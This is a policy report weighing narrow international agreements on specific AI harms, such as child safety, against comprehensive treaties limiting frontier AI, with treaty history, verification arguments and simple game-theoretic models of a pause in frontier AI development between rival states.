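# Narrow treaties on specific AI harms and their effect on wider international agreement

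## What narrow and comprehensive AI agreements are

A narrow international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) covers a single harm, product or practice, such as the use of AI to make sexual images of children. A comprehensive agreement aims to govern AI, or advanced AI, as a whole.

Governments readily agree that children need protection from AI. The child-rights group 5Rights Foundation noted in *AI Treaty recognises child rights, fails on corporate oversight* that 193 states adopted a United Nations resolution on the rights of the child in the digital environment in November 2023. In July 2026 governments, UN agencies and technology companies launched a coalition on children's rights and AI in Geneva. Its starting point is the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which more states have ratified than any other treaty on human rights, according to Global Issues' *New coalition puts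 children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). On 10 November 2026 dozens of countries signed a declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

No treaty, however, limits what developers may build in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nine heads of state or government signed a declaration on frontier AI in Paris the day before, but the United States and China were not among them. Some advocates conclude that governments should begin with specific harms and expand from there. Others want to go straight to limits on frontier AI, or to run separate agreements side by side. The choice depends on whether narrow agreements win over the states that matter, whether the methods for checking compliance with one agreement can be used for another, and whether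 small agreements lead to larger ones or replace them.

The contrast is partly due to the form of the texts. The signature counts, dozens against nine, are fair to compare because both Paris texts were declarations, though the one on frontier AI went into some detail about testing and incident reports. Comparing a declaration on children with the lack of a treaty on frontier AI is less fair, because a government takes on much more when it joins a treaty.

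### How a treaty comes about

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. The first treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the European Union (EU). The Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence deals with what AI may do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the convention's five-year negotiation from May 2019, when the Council's Committee of Ministers called for a study of whether a legal framework was feasible. An expert committee delivered the study in December 2020. A second committee, in which the United States and other non-members took part, published a first draft in June 2022, revised it heavily in July 2023 and settled the final draft in March 2024. The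 Committee of Ministers adopted the text in May 2024.

The AI convention then opened for signature on 5 September 2024. A state that signs a treaty declares that it intends to join. The treaty does not yet bind it, but the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A signatory becomes bound by ratifying, which often requires a parliament's approval. The European Parliament consented to the AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Some signatories never ratify. The United States signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 and still has not ratified it.

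A treaty that one party has ratified has no force until enough others ratify it too. The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three, so the convention needs four more, including at least three from member states. A waiting period of about three months follows. If all four had arrived on 5 December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

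A declaration takes effect as a political commitment when leaders sign it. It needs no ratification, and a government that later ignores it commits no legal breach. A company pledge has the same weakness, and companies are not parties to international law in the way states are. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) combines government and company commitments. Governments promised, for example, safe channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised mechanisms to shut down their own models, even during training. The declaration contains no penalty for signatories that fail to deliver, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Still, a declaration is quick, and the companies that build the models can sign it themselves.

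Treaties can also be linked to one another. A framework convention sets aims, creates institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The usual example is the 1992 UN climate convention, which set a general aim and established a yearly conference. Numerical limits on emissions came five years later in the Kyoto Protocol. An optional protocol is a separate treaty attached to an existing one, and states may choose whether to join it. For example, an optional protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 2000, deals only with children in armed conflict.

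Verification means collecting and checking evidence that parties are keeping to an agreement. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the nuclear material in civilian plants and compare it with the accounts that governments submit. Many treaties have no such checks and rely on what each government reports about itself.

### Few harms, few members, light duties

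People call an agreement "narrow" in at least three senses: it covers few harms, has few members, or places light duties on them. These properties vary independently, as some well-known treaties show.

| Treaty | Subject | Members | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987, ended 2019) | One class of land-based missiles | Two at signature | Destroy the missiles and admit the other side's inspectors |
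| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | One class of weapons | 193 | Destroy stocks, declare chemical plants, admit international inspectors |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) | Almost every part of a child's life | 196 | Adopt suitable laws and policies, report periodically to a committee |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Almost all civilian uses of AI | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Adopt suitable measures, report periodically to the other parties |

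The missile treaty had a narrow subject and few members, and its requirements were extremely demanding. The chemical weapons treaty also has a narrow subject, but nearly every state belongs to it and lets inspectors in. A treaty on a single AI harm can therefore require more of its members than a treaty on all of AI.

In this report, "narrow" describes only an agreement's subject matter, not how strict it is or how many states have joined. Draft treaties on frontier AI count as comprehensive because they would govern advanced AI as a whole, even if only a few states joined at first.

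Although these properties are independent, negotiators trade them against each other. They often lighten a treaty's duties so that reluctant states will accept a broad subject. The Council of Europe's convention is the clearest example in AI.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Hickok and Shattuck (2024) recalled in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* that the convention was originally meant to be comprehensive and far-reaching, covering both public bodies and companies. Its subject did stay broad, since it defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. That definition covers both credit-scoring programs and frontier models.

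The content of the duties shrank, as the choice of a framework convention had already suggested it would. According to Stoyanova, the 2020 study gave three reasons for preferring this form to an ordinary convention: detailed obligations might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Most articles of the final text accordingly require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards goals such as transparency or reliability, so a government that already has suitable laws can comply by keeping them. Each party must assess the need for a moratorium or ban only for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A single sentence covers children and people with disabilities, requiring governments to take account of their "specific needs and vulnerabilities".

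#### Companies

The early drafts would have covered AI activities by both public and private bodies. They also gave individuals concrete rights, including a right to human review of decisions. Stoyanova found that the July 2023 draft removed both the direct regulation of companies and most of the individual rights, and that neither returned.

Under the final text, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For companies' other activities, which include most of what AI developers do, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Under the official commentary, voluntary measures are one way to meet this duty, so a government could comply without passing a law. A party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at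 any time.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, as the European Commission (2025) had proposed in a draft declaration. The EU had passed that act before it signed the convention, so its promise was easy to keep. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The remaining eighteen signatories can still choose either approach when they ratify.

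#### Exemptions and oversight

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security provision as a blanket exemption. That is slightly too strong, because the convention still requires these activities to respect international law, including human rights law. However, parties do not have to report to each other on whether their activities comply.

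The convention also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters more for frontier AI, because a developer could train a very capable model largely outside the treaty's scope. The Paris Declaration does address training and internal use, but it is not binding.

Oversight of the convention is mostly domestic. Each party appoints its own independent body to oversee compliance, and reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. No party or international body has a right to inspect anything, so by the definition above, the convention has reporting but hardly any verification between states. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave on about three months' notice.

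#### What the concessions bought

Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, attributes the flexible rule on companies to the United States and its non-European allies. In this account, the EU gave way because the United States might otherwise have left the talks. Hickok and Shattuck also described reports of American pressure for a "carve-out" while the talks were still going on. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, as Stoyanova points out, the Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential. But the drafts show that the text moved in the direction the United States reportedly wanted.

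Critics thought the concessions went too far. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the delegates that a treaty that left out private-sector AI would ignore the greatest risk to public safety. Hickok and Shattuck proposed keeping the strong text and giving hesitant states extra time, or even individual exceptions, so that one country's difficulties would not lower the standard for all. For a possible UN treaty, Javadi preferred a binding agreement with fewer members that could grow later. Under both proposals, the obligations would stay strong even if participation was weaker.

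The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly was less critical. It acknowledged that the provisions were general and abstract because the drafters had to accommodate diverse legal and political traditions, and it urged member states to apply the convention fully to companies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

In the best defence of the text, Stoyanova argues that abstract wording need not mean weak obligations, because the convention requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights law, and courts can use its principles to work out what that law requires of AI. The European Court of Human Rights regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties in this way. The argument is persuasive for the Council's member states, which answer to that court, but much less so for the United States, Canada or Japan, which do not.

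The convention has 21 signatories: fifteen Council of Europe members, five other states and the EU. According to the Council of Europe, Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026. A Council of Europe leaflet describes the signatories as including all G7 members, which is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, since none of them has signed separately. Only the EU has ratified the convention, more than two years after it opened for signature.

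The concessions on companies secured the United States' signature on the first day, but it has not ratified the convention and so is not yet bound by it. China, which took no part in the drafting, cannot sign. It could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the parties' unanimous consent.

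## The case for starting with specific harms

The Council of Europe's negotiators kept their treaty's subject broad and made its duties lighter. People who want to start with specific harms propose that governments instead choose a subject narrow enough that they can accept firm duties on it, then use what they build and learn to negotiate a broader agreement.

### Who makes the argument

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024), at the University of Cambridge, made an early version of this argument for AI in *Moving beyond competition*. They used ChatGPT to help sort 714 policy documents by theme, and looked for themes shared by the four bodies that produced them: the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They recommended that countries cooperate on AI in agriculture, education, cybersecurity, environmental policy and healthcare,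 keep their autonomy in sensitive areas, and later "scale successful approaches to more challenging domains".

This method can show that four organisations write about similar topics, but that is weak evidence that rivals would cooperate. China belongs to neither NATO nor the OECD, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2024) itself described the organisations in the report as "western-anchored". Apart from cybersecurity, the five fields are mostly areas for sharing the benefits of AI, so the report gives more support for starting small than for starting with harms.

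A clearer advocate is Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggested an agenda for the official dialogue on AI that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to open. Xiao considers misuse by terrorists and criminals the most promising area for early cooperation. Xiao also thinks systemic risks, meaning AI's effects on whole societies, may be "the easiest place for the two governments to demonstrate goodwill". These risks include harm to children.

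In late 2025, the AI news publication Transformer made a similar argument about national and state laws in *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. It wrote that child safety measures may "lay the groundwork for wider action", including on frontier AI.

Others come close to the argument without making it. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge and common baselines for frontier systems, but did not claim that the pledge would lead to the baselines (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a strict frontier treaty, but an appendix describes a gradual route as a hypothetical scenario, without recommending it. The United States and China would begin with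 a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Other states would join at later stages.

Neither Xiao nor Transformer explains in much detail how a small agreement would produce a large one. Their proposals and older research on international cooperation together suggest four mechanisms. Governments can agree more easily on a harm that everyone can see. A standing body can take on new tasks. A government that keeps a small promise gives others evidence that it would keep larger ones. Early members can set the terms for those who join later.

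### A shared, visible harm makes agreement cheaper

Before governments can sign a treaty, they have to agree that a problem exists, settle on a remedy and decide what they are willing to give up. Most governments agreed long ago that sexual images of children are a problem. Their criminal codes already cover much of the conduct, and no government wants to defend it.

Agreement on frontier AI is harder at each stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports debate over whether AI poses risks on a par with nuclear war. The remedies would also restrict a technology that both the US and China consider strategic.

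Voters also support protecting children from AI. Transformer cites polls showing that 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the tech sector, and that 78% of the British public wanted safety checks on AI products before release. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, told Transformer that the issue had made safety part of a conversation otherwise about beating China. These polls concern domestic rules, and a voter who wants Congress to act may still dislike foreign inspectors. But they suggest that a leader would lose little support at home by signing a treaty to protect children from AI.

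The Group of Seven (G7) large democracies offer some support for starting with specific harms. At talks in Paris, they agreed their first joint approach to protecting children online, as the UK government announced in *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online*. But these governments are mostly allies, and China is not among them. The more important question is whether a visible harm also makes agreement easier between rivals, and the case for that rests mostly on argument. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, argues in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that the US and China could reduce shared risks without "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". Chan would begin with non-binding guidelines on how frontier models handle requests related to cyberattacks and to chemical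 and biological weapons.

Chan's choice of harms matters because different harms involve different kinds of models. A guideline on biological weapons applies directly to the most capable models, while a ban on abuse images applies mainly to image generators, many of them small. Governments may agree most easily on the harms that have the least to do with frontier AI.

### A standing body can take on new tasks

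The theory behind this mechanism comes from the political scientist Ernst Haas, who studied the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s. Six Western European states had placed their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, which began work in 1952. Jean Monnet, the French official who designed the scheme, hoped that integrating one industry at a time would eventually lead to much wider integration.

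Haas called the process spillover and, in 1958, described two ways it works. One is technical. The price of steel depends partly on rail freight rates and taxes, so officials who want a single market in steel soon find they need common rules on transport too. The other is political. Companies, trade unions and parties learn to take their demands to the new body, and its staff have their own reasons to propose further work. In 1957 the same six states signed treaties creating a general common market and an atomic energy community.

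Spillover is not automatic. France's parliament rejected a European army in 1954, two years after the High Authority opened, and President de Gaulle slowed integration in the 1960s. Haas later declared the theory obsolete, though he took this back in his last book. The original case was also unusually favourable because the six members were neighbouring democracies with organised interest groups, and a central body made decisions that bound them.

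The closest AI proposal to a High Authority for a single harm is far weaker. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* called for an international institute on young people's safety with AI. The institute would provide continuity beyond a single summit, share evidence and develop guidance, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI advocates for global action on youth AI safety*. It would have no power over companies or states, and OpenAI's own products would be among those it examined.

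Still, the technical kind of spillover is plausible here. Chatbots for teenagers often run on the same models that worry people concerned about frontier AI. Staff who learn to test whether a model encourages self-harm could learn to test whether it helps with making a nerve agent, although they would need chemists and higher security clearances. Weiss compares testing AI products to crash-testing a child's car seat. Transformer suggests that such tests could also help with weapons risks and loss of control if governments applied them broadly.

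California's AB 1064 shows how easily a bill on a specific harm can lose the provision most useful against frontier risks. The original version of this child-safety bill would have required developers to put their models through a safety audit. Legislators removed that requirement, though they had no foreign rivals to negotiate with, and passed what Weiss calls a "watered-down" version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed even that, on the ground that it might amount to banning minors from using the products.

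The United States and China also offer a small test case. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed using that agreement as the basis for a wider dialogue on military AI, and the superintelligence treaty's appendix also builds on it. But Xiao wrote in September 2026 that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024, six months before the nuclear agreement. This is only weak evidence against Haas, because the nuclear agreement created no office, staff or meetings that could have carried the subject further. It does suggest that a statement of principle alone does little to bring about wider agreement.

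Xiao's own proposal takes account of this. Each government would name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies to handle problems such as unexpected behaviour by a frontier model or a large AI failure in critical infrastructure. Over time these could become a more formal crisis channel. Contact points are much less than an inspectorate, but they need staff, who can take on other work.

### A kept promise is evidence about larger ones

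A government considering a frontier treaty wants to know whether its rival would cheat. Since it cannot see the rival's intentions, it can look at the rival's record under an earlier agreement, including whether it reported on time, prosecuted its own companies for violations and admitted its mistakes.

How much a government can learn from this record depends on how a dishonest rival would have behaved. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. An honest rival would keep a child-safety promise 95% of the time. A dishonest one would keep it 90% of the time, because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. If the rival keeps the promise, the probability that it is dishonest falls from 50% to about 49%. If the rival had to give up so much that a dishonest one would keep the promise only 40% of the time, keeping it would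 lower that probability to about 30%.

Easy promises pose a problem for the stepping-stone argument. Governments agree to them more readily, but keeping them is weaker evidence that a government would keep harder ones. A state can punish people who make child abuse images and still hide a training run. The remedy would be a series of promises, each a little harder to keep than the last. Keeping a promise not to launch cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids would be stronger evidence than keeping one to protect children, provided that the victims could tell who had attacked them.

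Some early agreements would produce more relevant evidence, because a state's compliance would reveal something about its frontier AI work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours early agreements that keep later monitoring possible, and raises the idea of banning data centres on submarines or in bunkers. It also considers tracking the location of all AI chips, which would make a secret data centre much less likely. These subjects are narrow too, but they have much less popular appeal than child protection.

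### Early members can set terms for later ones

The usual worry about large treaties is that reluctant states lower the standard. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that a group can reach deeper cooperation, meaning larger changes in how its members act, if it starts with the most eager states and admits others in sequence than if it admits everyone at the start.

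Reluctant states can bargain over the standard if all states negotiate together, but if the keen states set it first, those that come later can only accept it or stay out. A reluctant state may well accept a rule it would have opposed in the original talks, because membership brings benefits and the rule will exist whether or not it joins. Once inside, it needs other members' votes to weaken the rule. Starting with the keen states could therefore produce the same final membership as negotiating with everyone at once, but with a higher standard. The European Union works roughly this way, since countries that want to join must adopt its existing body of law.

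The method works only if members control admission and outsiders lose something by staying out. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for example, restricted trade with non-members. A group of states with large markets might require independent testing of every AI model that children can use, and admit only states whose developers submit to the same tests.

However, Downs and colleagues describe adding states gradually, while starting with specific harms means adding subjects gradually, and the two can conflict. Guterres offered the child-safety pledge to the whole world at once, and if everyone joins at the start, there are no latecomers on whom the founders could impose terms. A small founding group would fit the theory better, but it must have something that the holdouts need. On frontier AI, the likely holdouts are the United States and China, which have the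 leading developers and can do without most such groups.

### A worked example

Several of these mechanisms involve verification, which a narrow treaty could help with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that states might cooperate only if they can check each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that effective checks could help bring about agreements, although the technology for most of the specific methods is not yet mature.

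A state is considering a treaty on frontier AI that would bring it a benefit of 10 units. It would lose 30 units if its rival broke the treaty without detection, and it puts the chance of this at 0.5. The expected loss of 15 exceeds the benefit of 10, so the state refuses to sign.

Now someone proposes a narrow treaty on child safety. It costs the state 1 and is worth 2, so the state would sign it for its own sake. The treaty also pays for verification: testers, secure laboratories and procedures for handling company secrets. Call the share of this capacity that transfers to the frontier treaty *t*, where 0 means none of it and 1 means all of it. Transfer lowers the chance of an undetected breach by 0.3*t*. The frontier treaty's net value to the state is then:

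10 − 30 × (0.5 − 0.3*t*) = 9*t* − 5

| Share that transfers (*t*) | Chance of undetected breach | Expected loss | Net value of frontier treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 15 | −5 |
| 1/2 | 0.35 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| 5/9 | 0.33 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 6 | 4 |

The state signs the frontier treaty only if *t* exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. With full transfer (*t* = 1), the frontier treaty is worth 4 after subtracting the expected loss. With half (*t* = 0.5), the state still refuses the frontier treaty but keeps a useful child-safety treaty.

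The result is sensitive to the other numbers. If full transfer cut the chance of a breach by only 0.15, the frontier treaty would still be worth −0.5 and the state would never sign. If the loss from an undetected breach were 50 instead of 30, the treaty would be worth exactly zero to the state even with full transfer. So the more a government fears a rival's secret progress, the less a partial improvement in verification will persuade it, unless it also values the treaty more. Trust from kept promises could lower the initial 0.5 chance of a breach, in which case less of the capacity would need to transfer.

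### What the argument assumes

#### Real transfer

In the example, *t* is given, but in practice it depends on what the narrow agreement requires. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies children's online safety, told Transformer that lawmakers can regulate harms or regulate the process by which companies build products. Livingstone prefers regulating the process because it can cover risks that nobody has thought of yet. Rules on process, such as testing before release, are also the most likely to carry over to frontier AI.

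Many child-safety measures would be of no obvious help in finding a hidden training run. One is age assurance, the checking of users' ages, which Weiss calls "the linchpin" of most regulation for children. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, fears a patchwork of laws that target different risks in different ways, and would prefer to cover risks to children under general requirements for transparency and auditing. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, raises a similar objection to international treaties on isolated issues with no regime to follow them. It recommends a framework convention that combines a wide scope with specific obligations. A narrow agreement is more likely to lead to a wider one if its text sets out the next step.

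#### Enough time

If a child-safety treaty took five years, as the Council of Europe's convention did, and a frontier treaty then took another five, governments starting in December 2026 would adopt the second text in late 2036 and would still have to ratify it. They could shorten this by starting the second negotiation before finishing the first, or by using declarations. But delay does harm if developers build data centres in the meantime that inspectors cannot later find.

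#### The same states in both agreements

The example assumes that the rival state also joins the narrow treaty. If the rival stays out, the inspectors gain their experience in other countries. Their methods may still be useful later, but they will not have visited the rival's laboratories, and the rival will have no record of compliance to show. A child-protection agreement among the G7 would have this problem with China. Xiao's proposal avoids it by starting with the United States and China, but its first steps are a dialogue and some contact points, which would give inspectors nothing to practise on.

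## The case for negotiating frontier AI limits first

Some advocates of a frontier treaty think governments should not begin with anything smaller. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every kind of thinking. In a footnote to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI advises governments against taking "smaller steps first", even steps designed to keep a later shutdown possible. It is not confident that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

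There are three separate arguments against starting with a narrow treaty. It might take the place of a frontier treaty, which is known as crowding out. It might have no effect on the most dangerous models. Or it might take so long that a frontier treaty comes too late.

### A small success can end the larger effort

Few diplomats know much about AI, and a government would probably send the same ones to talks on child safety and on frontier models. Leaders also have limited attention. A president who has just signed a treaty on children and AI can tell voters the government has dealt with AI, and many voters will not ask whether the treaty covers training runs.

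The coalition behind a child-protection treaty may break up once the treaty is agreed. Parents' groups and children's charities bring public sympathy that campaigners on frontier AI lack, but many of them care mainly about children and would have less reason to keep lobbying. Campaigners on frontier AI might therefore prefer to negotiate both subjects together, so that a government that wants credit for protecting children has to accept limits on training too.

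Nuclear testing is a partial precedent. In the 1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests reached cows' milk, and researchers in St Louis found radioactive strontium in baby teeth. Public alarm helped persuade the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in 1963 to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests continued with much less protest, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The UN General Assembly did not adopt a ban on all tests until 1996, and the ban has still not entered into force.

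But the three governments had first tried to negotiate a complete ban and failed to agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. So the partial ban may not have displaced anything they were about to sign. Survey experiments can test whether voters lose interest after a partial measure, but it is much harder to find out what governments would otherwise have done.

### Good compliance can be misleading

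A narrow treaty might relieve even more pressure if all its members kept to it. In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, found that states usually comply with treaties even though violators rarely face punishment. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or social and economic change, and thought advice and technical help worked better than sanctions.

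Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the finding but not the conclusion, because governments choose which treaties to write and mostly write ones that require little of them. The article compares them to a school orchestra that has lost three quarters of its rehearsals and may still make few mistakes, but perhaps only because it now plays easier pieces. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, likewise explains that governments are often unsure how burdensome a commitment will be, so they negotiate "shallow" agreements that require roughly what they would do anyway.

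Downs and colleagues also model how much enforcement a deeper treaty needs. In their model, two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. A deeper cut benefits both but makes cheating more tempting, so each country has to threaten longer retaliation. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37%.

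A treaty requiring states to prosecute people who make child abuse images would be shallow in this sense in states whose laws already require this. Compliance would again be weak evidence that states would keep harder promises, and the treaty's staff would learn little about how to punish a major power. The argument also raises a difficulty for supporters of a frontier treaty, which would be very deep and so would need much stronger enforcement than most existing agreements have.

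### How likely crowding out would have to be

The earlier worked example can show how much crowding out would make starting small a mistake. There, the child-safety treaty has a net value of 1 to a state, and the frontier treaty is worth another 4 if all of the child-safety treaty's verification capacity transfers to it.

Let *c* be the chance that the narrow treaty stops the frontier talks. Let *q* be the chance that states would build the verification for a frontier treaty without the narrow one. Starting small is then worth 1 + 4(1 − *c*) on average, and going straight to frontier limits is worth 4*q*. Starting small is better if:

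1 + 4(1 − *c*) > 4*q*, or *c* < 1.25 − *q*

This calculation assumes that states going straight to frontier limits never get the child-safety treaty. If they could sign it afterwards in any case, the direct route would be worth 1 more, and starting small would be better only if *c* were below 1 − *q*.

| Chance of building verification anyway (*q*) | Starting small is better if *c* is below | The same, if states can sign the child-safety treaty later |
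|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

So the acceptable risk of crowding out falls from high to very low as one becomes more optimistic about direct talks. The example favors the narrow route by assuming full transfer. If too little transfers for the state to sign the frontier treaty, the narrow route is worth only 1. Going direct is then better whenever *q* exceeds 0.25, provided that states give up the child-safety treaty by going direct.

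### Rules on chatbots do not limit training

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI suggests asking whether a proposed treaty would prevent what people are worried about, and whether countries could verify it. A treaty on chatbots for children would fail the first test for frontier AI, however well it protected children. A developer could check users' ages, block sexual content and alert parents to signs of self-harm while training a far more capable model in the same data centre. Child-safety rules also usually apply to products that children can use, and a company might keep its most dangerous model for internal research.

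A model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, so the timing of limits matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments need to stop development before a developer trains such a model. Once one exists, they would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new models, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

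The argument is weaker against rules on how companies build and test their products, since the same tests could be used to check for other dangers. Protecting children is also worthwhile in itself, so a child-safety treaty's irrelevance to frontier AI counts against signing it first only if doing so would delay or displace a frontier treaty.

One proposal for a frontier treaty gives some support to starting with visible harms. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) acknowledge that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. They want companies to report harm caused by AI, partly because the reports could build support for stronger measures. Evidence of harm to children is the most likely to build that support.

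### Computing power keeps growing

Even if a narrow treaty reliably led to a frontier treaty, the frontier treaty could come too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. If that trend continued while governments spent five years on a child-safety treaty, inspectors would have to look for groups of chips about 240 times smaller than at the start.

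If delay halved the value of the frontier treaty in the worked example from 4 to 2, starting small would be worth 1 + 2(1 − *c*). With *q* at 0.5, starting small would be better only if *c* were below 0.5, rather than below 0.75 as before. With *q* at 0.9, going direct would be better even with no risk of crowding out.

#### A model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies the related problem of how long two rival countries can keep up a pause in frontier AI while their computing power continues to grow. In the paper's scenario, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, and one is six months behind the other.

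The leader fears that the follower will cheat. A follower makes progress through its own research and through what Gan calls diffusion, which is picking up ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. But it contributes less as the gap narrows, so a follower that cheats needs 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that has stopped. This gives the leader 12 months to discover the secret programme and restart its own.

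The model then gives each country a payoff:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| Both race | 1.0 each |
| One cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 for the cheater, 0.6 for the other |

If a country discovers in time that the other is cheating, it resumes racing and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Let *p* be the chance of timely discovery. The average payoff from cheating is then 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), compared with 2.5 for keeping to the pause. Cheating stops being the better choice on average once *p* reaches about 32%. That is enough to deter a country that compares average payoffs, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

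The chance of discovery depends on how intensively the countries monitor each other and how long they have. If monitoring produces on average *m* discoveries a month and the window lasts *w* months, the chance of discovery is *p* = 1 − e^(−*mw*). For *p* to reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the monitoring the countries need.

Monitoring also costs money. In the example, each country pays 27*m* and will pay no more than 1.5, its gain from a joint pause over a race. That limits *m* to about 0.056. Together, the two conditions mean the window must last at least 6.89 months.

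But the window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power from its first day, so it catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheated a year later and 5.74 months after two years. At month 18.9 the window falls to 6.89 months, and after that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, even if nobody has cheated and the leader is still just as far ahead.

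| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

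Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Even when the conditions hold, the countries might still race. The results also change a lot with the assumed danger. The physical part of the model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, but Gan used 40% to calculate the payoffs. If the payoffs use the physical part's risks instead, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it discovered cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The finding that growing computing power reduces the time to respond is more robust. It held in every variation that began with any time to respond.

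The model counts time from the start of the pause, so it does not directly measure the harm of spending years on another treaty first. If the follower used those years to match the leader's computing power, a pause might be impossible from the outset. But the model also gives a reason to start with a narrow treaty. If experience from that treaty halved the cost of monitoring, a later pause could last about 13 months longer.

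### What the draft treaties would require

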